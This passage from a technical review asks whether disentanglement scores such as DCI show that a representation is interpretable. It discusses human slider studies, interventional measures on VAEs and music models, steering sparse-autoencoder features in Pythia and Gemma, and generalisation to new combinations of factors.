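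The dependence on a chosen list of factors can be defended. Eastwood and Williams present the factors of a synthetic dataset as an ideal representation by design, so D and C measure how closely a code matches the factors the evaluator chose. Someone who needs separate controls for red, green and blue is right to mark down a code that offers hue and brightness instead. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise treat the choice of factors as specific to the application, and Joshi and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the representation alone which description is appropriate.

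This defence also limits what a low D means, because the code's variables may still have clear meanings that are not on the list. If several descriptions are reasonable, an evaluator can compute D for each, but should choose the descriptions before seeing the results, since the best of many scores will look good partly by chance. The defence doesn't cover the orientation of a square, because the evaluator is asking for something that the image doesn't show.

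## Whether high scores mean a representation is interpretable

Whether a high disentanglement score (D) proves that a code is easy to interpret depends on what "interpretable" means.

### Reading, control and use

Suppose that the code variable c_1 matters only for the size of an object, so that its D_i is 1. Someone who calls c_1 interpretable may be making any of these claims:

- Reading: a person who sees the value of c_1 can tell how big the object is.
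- Control: changing c_1 changes the object's size and nothing else.
- Use: the model itself relies on c_1 when it does something that depends on size.

DCI is mainly relevant to reading a representation. The probes predict the factors from the code, as a human reader would, so high disentanglement (D) and accurate probes together mean that most of the important variables each carry information about one listed factor. A person may still need more help than a probe does. If a variable stored the ten hues of 3D Shapes in a scrambled order, a random forest could learn the order, and D, completeness (C) and informativeness (I) could all be perfect, but a person would need a lookup table.

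DCI doesn't test whether code variables control the model's output, because the evaluator never changes a variable and observes the effect. It also doesn't test whether the model uses the information in the code. A VAE's decoder receives only the code, so it uses any variable that affects the image. But researchers also train encoders on the internal activations of finished models, which work without the encoder. The resulting code may contain information that the model never uses.

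### How people do with disentangled codes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared D with how well people could work with a code. They used dSprites and their own dataset, Sinelines, in which each example is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Its five factors are the line's slope and intercept and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, they tested an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a model whose five code variables were the true factors.

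In the main task, participants saw a starting picture and a target picture, and moved sliders, one for each code variable, until the pictures matched by at least 90%. They could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online answered five questions with each of the three models. Afterwards, they rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Dataset | Model | D | Questions solved | Difficulty |
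|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, people solved more questions with codes with a higher D. The difference between the autoencoder and the true factors was highly significant, while the VAE's differences from the other two were only marginal.

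The VAEs for dSprites and Sinelines both had a D of 0.40, but people found the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE nearly as easy as the true factors. Interviews with a few other participants suggest why. In the Sinelines VAE, one slider controlled the slope and another the height of the curve, so only the wave was confusing. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the object diagonally. The same average D can come from a code with some clean variables or from one that mixes even simple movements.

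This task is closer to control than to reading, since participants watch what the decoder does as they move the sliders. Ross and colleagues also ran a task closer to reading, in which participants saw a picture and had to say whether one hidden code variable was low, medium or high, with sample pictures to help them. On dSprites, they were right 75% of the time with the true factors and 61% with the autoencoder. On Sinelines, they did better with the autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%). Neither difference was significant after correcting for the study's 435 statistical tests.

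The interviews suggest that people did this task by matching pictures, without trying to understand the variables. The autoencoder's sample curves were so alike that matching was sometimes trivial. With the true factors, some questions were close to impossible, because a phase near 0 looks the same as a phase near 2π. The result is therefore weak evidence against D as a measure of readability, but it shows that a perfect D doesn't make every variable easy to read from examples.

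D cannot be computed for handwritten digits, because they have no list of true factors, but people can still try to reconstruct them with sliders. Ross and colleagues had 105 people do this, each with one model. When the models had five code variables, participants solved 38% of the questions with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 62% with a β-TCVAE, and 73% with a β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels. So a method designed for disentanglement seemed to help people with real images, although the best model needed labels. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved no questions. They kept 88% of the people who tried the ten-variable version of the labelled model and only 42% of those who tried the ten-variable autoencoder.

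Longer codes were also harder to understand. In interviews with ten people, five for each code length, average agreement with the statement that they understood many of the variables was 3.6 out of 5 when the labelled model had five variables and 2.4 when it had ten. D doesn't account for this, since it averages over variables and doesn't count how many a person has to keep in mind.

### Prediction and intervention in generative models

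A decoder can ignore a variable that predicts a factor perfectly. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) point out that scores based on the encoder alone can't detect this. They propose intervening on each variable to measure its effect. The evaluator replaces the value of one variable in a code, decodes the result into an image and encodes that image again. If the variable still has its new value, the decoder must have used the variable.

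To connect variables with factors, the evaluator draws the replacement values from images that differ in only one factor. This gives a table whose entry M_cj is the response of code variable j when its values come from images that differ only in factor c. The causal disentanglement score is

(sum over j of the largest M_cj) / (sum of all M_cj),

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 1 if each variable responds to a single factor. The table resembles R, but its entries come from changes to the code and not from predictions. One limitation is that the model's own encoder has to detect the changes, so the score misses any effect on the image that the encoder doesn't register.

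In *Is Disentanglement enough?*, Pati and Lerch (2021) found a large gap between prediction and control in models of music. They trained three kinds of VAE on synthetic two-bar melodies with nine known factors, such as scale and rhythm, and used labels to tie each factor to its own code variable. All three kinds had similar scores for the mutual information gap (MIG), SAP and modularity, which the study used in place of DCI. All three also reconstructed melodies with over 90% accuracy.

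The models differed greatly when Pati and Lerch changed the code variables and decoded the results. In AR-VAE, changing the variable for scale left the scale unchanged. In I-VAE, changing the variable for rhythm produced only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms. The encoders had sorted existing melodies neatly, but the decoders failed in some regions of the code space. When the researchers decoded 10,000 random codes, 54% of the factor values were valid for the best kind of model and 24% for AR-VAE.

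### Steering features in language models

Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature stands for one concept, and that changing a feature while the model runs, called steering, will change only that concept in the output. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tests whether high DCI scores predict this kind of control.

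The researchers wrote a grammar that generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could also control how often positive sentiment and science occurred together.

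The researchers trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A ReLU SAE penalises the total activation of its features, while a Top-K SAE keeps only the strongest features for each input, here 128. SpADE allows more irregular arrangements of concepts. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between the activations for two sentences. For comparison, they also trained linear probes directly on the labels. The probes matched the concepts more closely than the SAE features did, except when sentiment and domain were almost perfectly correlated.

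Every kind of SAE scored high on D, I and explicitness (E) but low on C. The original activations did not score high on all three of D, I and E. Most of the important SAE features therefore seemed to represent one concept each, and simple probes could recover all four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes restricted to a limited number of features generally improved little beyond about ten, though with the ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

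The low C is more striking than it looks, because sharing a concept among a given number of features lowers C less when the code is long. In an SAE with 4,096 features, a concept that ten features shared equally would still have a C of 0.72. A much lower C would mean that the probes drew on far more than ten features, even if ten were almost enough. The high D deserves more caution, because long codes can inflate it.

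The researchers then turned to steering. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they found the feature whose activation correlated most with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer measured the effect. Let Δ_ij be the change in the log-odds of value j (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternatives) after steering the feature for value i. Then

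selectivity of feature i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|

independence of value i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ji|,

where j runs over the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its side effects. Independence compares the effect that the right feature has on a concept with the effects of features meant for other concepts. Both can exceed 1 because the sums leave out the intended effect.

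These are the mean scores for three of the SAE types. The number before each slash is for a correlation of 0.1 between science and positive sentiment in the training data, and the number after it is for a correlation of 0.9:

| SAE | Pythia, selectivity | Pythia, independence | Gemma, selectivity | Gemma, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
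| Top-K | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.72 |

Steering usually moved the target concept in the right direction, but it moved others too. For a feature with a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is about 0.4 times the intended one. The total also counts a shift in tense twice, as a rise for the past and a fall for the present. Even allowing for this, the side effects are large for features that each seemed to represent one concept.

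The best selectivity for any feature was 1.29 and the best independence for any value was 1.67, so the researchers could steer a few concepts fairly cleanly, although the averages don't show this. Raising the correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on either score.

Some of the apparent side effects could be errors by the final-layer probes. The researchers checked that each probe performed at chance level on the other concepts, so the probes did not confuse the concepts in ordinary sentences. However, setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may push the activations well outside the range on which the probes were trained.

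When the researchers steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² was at least 0.98 in every case). Interactions between features therefore don't explain the side effects, and an engineer could predict the joint effect of two features by measuring each one alone, even if neither is selective.

### Why a good predictor can have side effects

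The importance matrix R records which features help predict a concept on ordinary inputs. The effect of steering with a feature depends instead on what the feature adds to the activations and how later layers respond.

Suppose the later layers read sentiment along a direction a in activation space, and tense along a perpendicular direction u. The SAE has two features that respond to positive sentiment: one adds a + u to the activations and the other adds a − u. In ordinary sentences, the two always fire together, so the u parts cancel and the tense stays the same. Both features predict only sentiment, so both have a D_i of 1. But steering only the a + u feature moves the activations as far along the tense direction as along the sentiment direction.

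In this example, the only warning sign among the scores is that completeness (C) is below 1, which happens because two features share one concept. The low C in the experiment is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it. They had expected a low C to make steering too weak, not to cause side effects.

Good control doesn't guarantee a high D either. In the earlier latent traversal example, changing c_1 affected only the object's size, although c_1 was a mixture of size and hue.

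### Features that detect and features that control

Another explanation is that the researchers steered the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that detect a concept in the input from features that affect the output. It gives each feature two scores based on the words its direction promotes most strongly. The input score measures how well these words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when someone steers the feature. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even if they seemed relevant to the concept.

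If detection and control belong to different features, a high D for the detectors is little evidence about control. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tried to allow for this by choosing features differently. It multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of a final-layer probe's output with respect to that feature, which approximates the effect of removing the feature. For each concept, it then steered the feature with the highest average product. Steering these features affected the target concepts much more than before, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

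So choosing influential features did not fix the side effects. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the method favours features with large effects, whether or not those effects are confined to one concept. The researchers did not select features for high output scores or for a lack of side effects.

The features with the highest estimated influence on ordinary sentences had much larger effects than the features that correlated best with the concepts. This suggests that the feature that best detects a concept is often not the one the model relies on most.

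*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports part of this account. It tests the common practice of ranking features by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour and steering the top few. Across several tasks and steering methods, this was not the best choice. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a trained probe steered about equally well, and the paper suggests adding such related features to the selection. This fits the low completeness of SAEs, since steering only the top feature leaves out the others that share the concept.

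### New combinations of factors

Researchers have also hoped that a model with a disentangled code would handle new combinations of familiar factors. For example, such a model that has learned about red triangles and blue squares should recognise or draw a blue triangle.

Eastwood and Williams regarded their test on reddish teapots seen from above as a bonus, not a core part of the evaluation. With random forests, InfoGAN had the highest D but about twice the VAE's error on these images. PCA had the lowest D and the highest error, 0.55. D therefore separated PCA from the neural models but did not show which neural model did best.

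Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this more systematically by removing images from dSprites and 3D Shapes before training. They trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, whose D, measured with lasso, varied widely. They also trained a decoder that received the true factors as its code, which made the code perfectly disentangled. The models then had to reconstruct the missing images. These were the tests on dSprites:

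| Images missing from training | Result |
|---|---|
| small ellipses in one corner, at orientations from 120 to 240 degrees | all models succeeded |
| squares in the right half of the picture | all models failed |
| every shape in the right half of the picture | all models failed |

The results on 3D Shapes followed the same pattern. D made no difference to success on either dataset, but it did affect how the models failed. When asked for a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in training.

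The researchers reported only the most disentangled of three seeds, which would be a weak basis for a ranking. However, the decoder that received the true factors had a lower reconstruction loss than the other models and still couldn't produce the missing combinations. This makes the result more convincing, because flaws in the code can't explain that decoder's failure.

In a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined whether the encoder or the decoder was responsible. They trained models to combine two images, for example by taking the shape from one and the position from the other. This task produced highly disentangled codes, with alignment scores typically above 0.95 in the models they examined. The models still failed on squares on the right side of the image in dSprites and on blue or purple pill-shaped objects in 3D Shapes.

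The errors began in the encoders, which gave many of the unseen combinations codes that overlapped with those of familiar ones. As a result, someone who relied on the shape variable, which worked well on all the familiar images, could misread the shape of a square on the right. A D computed on familiar combinations can't reveal this, so an evaluator who cares about new combinations has to score them separately.

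Montero and colleagues also describe a study in which Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches. The models had moderate success with new combinations on artificial datasets such as 3D Shapes, but did much worse on more realistic images.

CLIP models, which match images with text, provide some evidence in favour of disentanglement. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), Abbasi and colleagues (2024) applied DCI and other measures to CLIP models and found that the more disentangled ones were more accurate on unfamiliar pairs of attributes and objects. This is a correlation between models that can also differ in size and training data. Montero and colleagues mention the possibility that sufficiently rich training data could let a model handle new combinations without a disentangled code. If such data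 also made codes more disentangled, the correlation would appear even if disentanglement had no effect.

### Models without a complete list of factors

An evaluator can list every factor that varies in dSprites, but nobody can do this for the text that a language model processes. The four concepts in the steering experiment are a tiny selection of those factors. DCI can still be computed from a partial list, but the scores don't mean quite the same thing.

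D is the score most affected, because it only measures mixing among the listed concepts. Suppose a feature is equally important for predicting sentiment and formality, and unimportant for everything else. If the list contains sentiment, tense, voice and domain, the feature has a D_i of 1. Adding formality as a fifth concept lowers it to 0.57. A high D for a short list is therefore weak evidence that the features are free of other concepts, but a clearly low D is still good evidence of mixing.

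C and I depend less on which other concepts are on the list. Each concept has its own probe, so adding formality would not change the C and I values for sentiment. The finding that SAEs spread each concept over many features is therefore safer to generalise than the finding that each feature represents one concept.

Missing information is also harder to notice when the list of factors is incomplete. Joshi and colleagues showed that D and C don't always reveal that the code has lost a factor. If that factor isn't on the list, the informativeness score, I, doesn't reveal the loss either, because no probe is trained to predict the factor.

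The practice of creating balanced data with known labels carries over best from synthetic images. The grammar in the steering experiment produced such data for four concepts, as the complete grid does for 3D Shapes, and this made D, C and the steering scores comparable on the same concepts. But the text was artificial. The researchers note that their sentences are much narrower than the usual SAE training text, and that they studied only concepts with a few fixed values.

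Other work on SAEs uses measures that don't need a complete list of factors. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce the splitting of concepts across features, reports several of them. One is AutoInterp, which replaces the human reader with a language model and uses the model's prediction accuracy as the score. Another detects a kind of splitting in which an SAE learns "B excluding A" instead of a feature for B. The evaluation also includes a benchmark for separating independent attributes in language models.

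*C²R* also reports a score that bears on use. It compares the language model's normal output with its output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations:

1 − KL(original, reconstruction) / KL(original, zeros),

where both KL divergences compare distributions of predicted words, and "zeros" means that the activations are all set to 0. A score near 1 means that the features together preserve most of what the model needs to make its predictions. It does not show which feature the model relies on for sentiment, or whether changing that feature would leave the tense alone.
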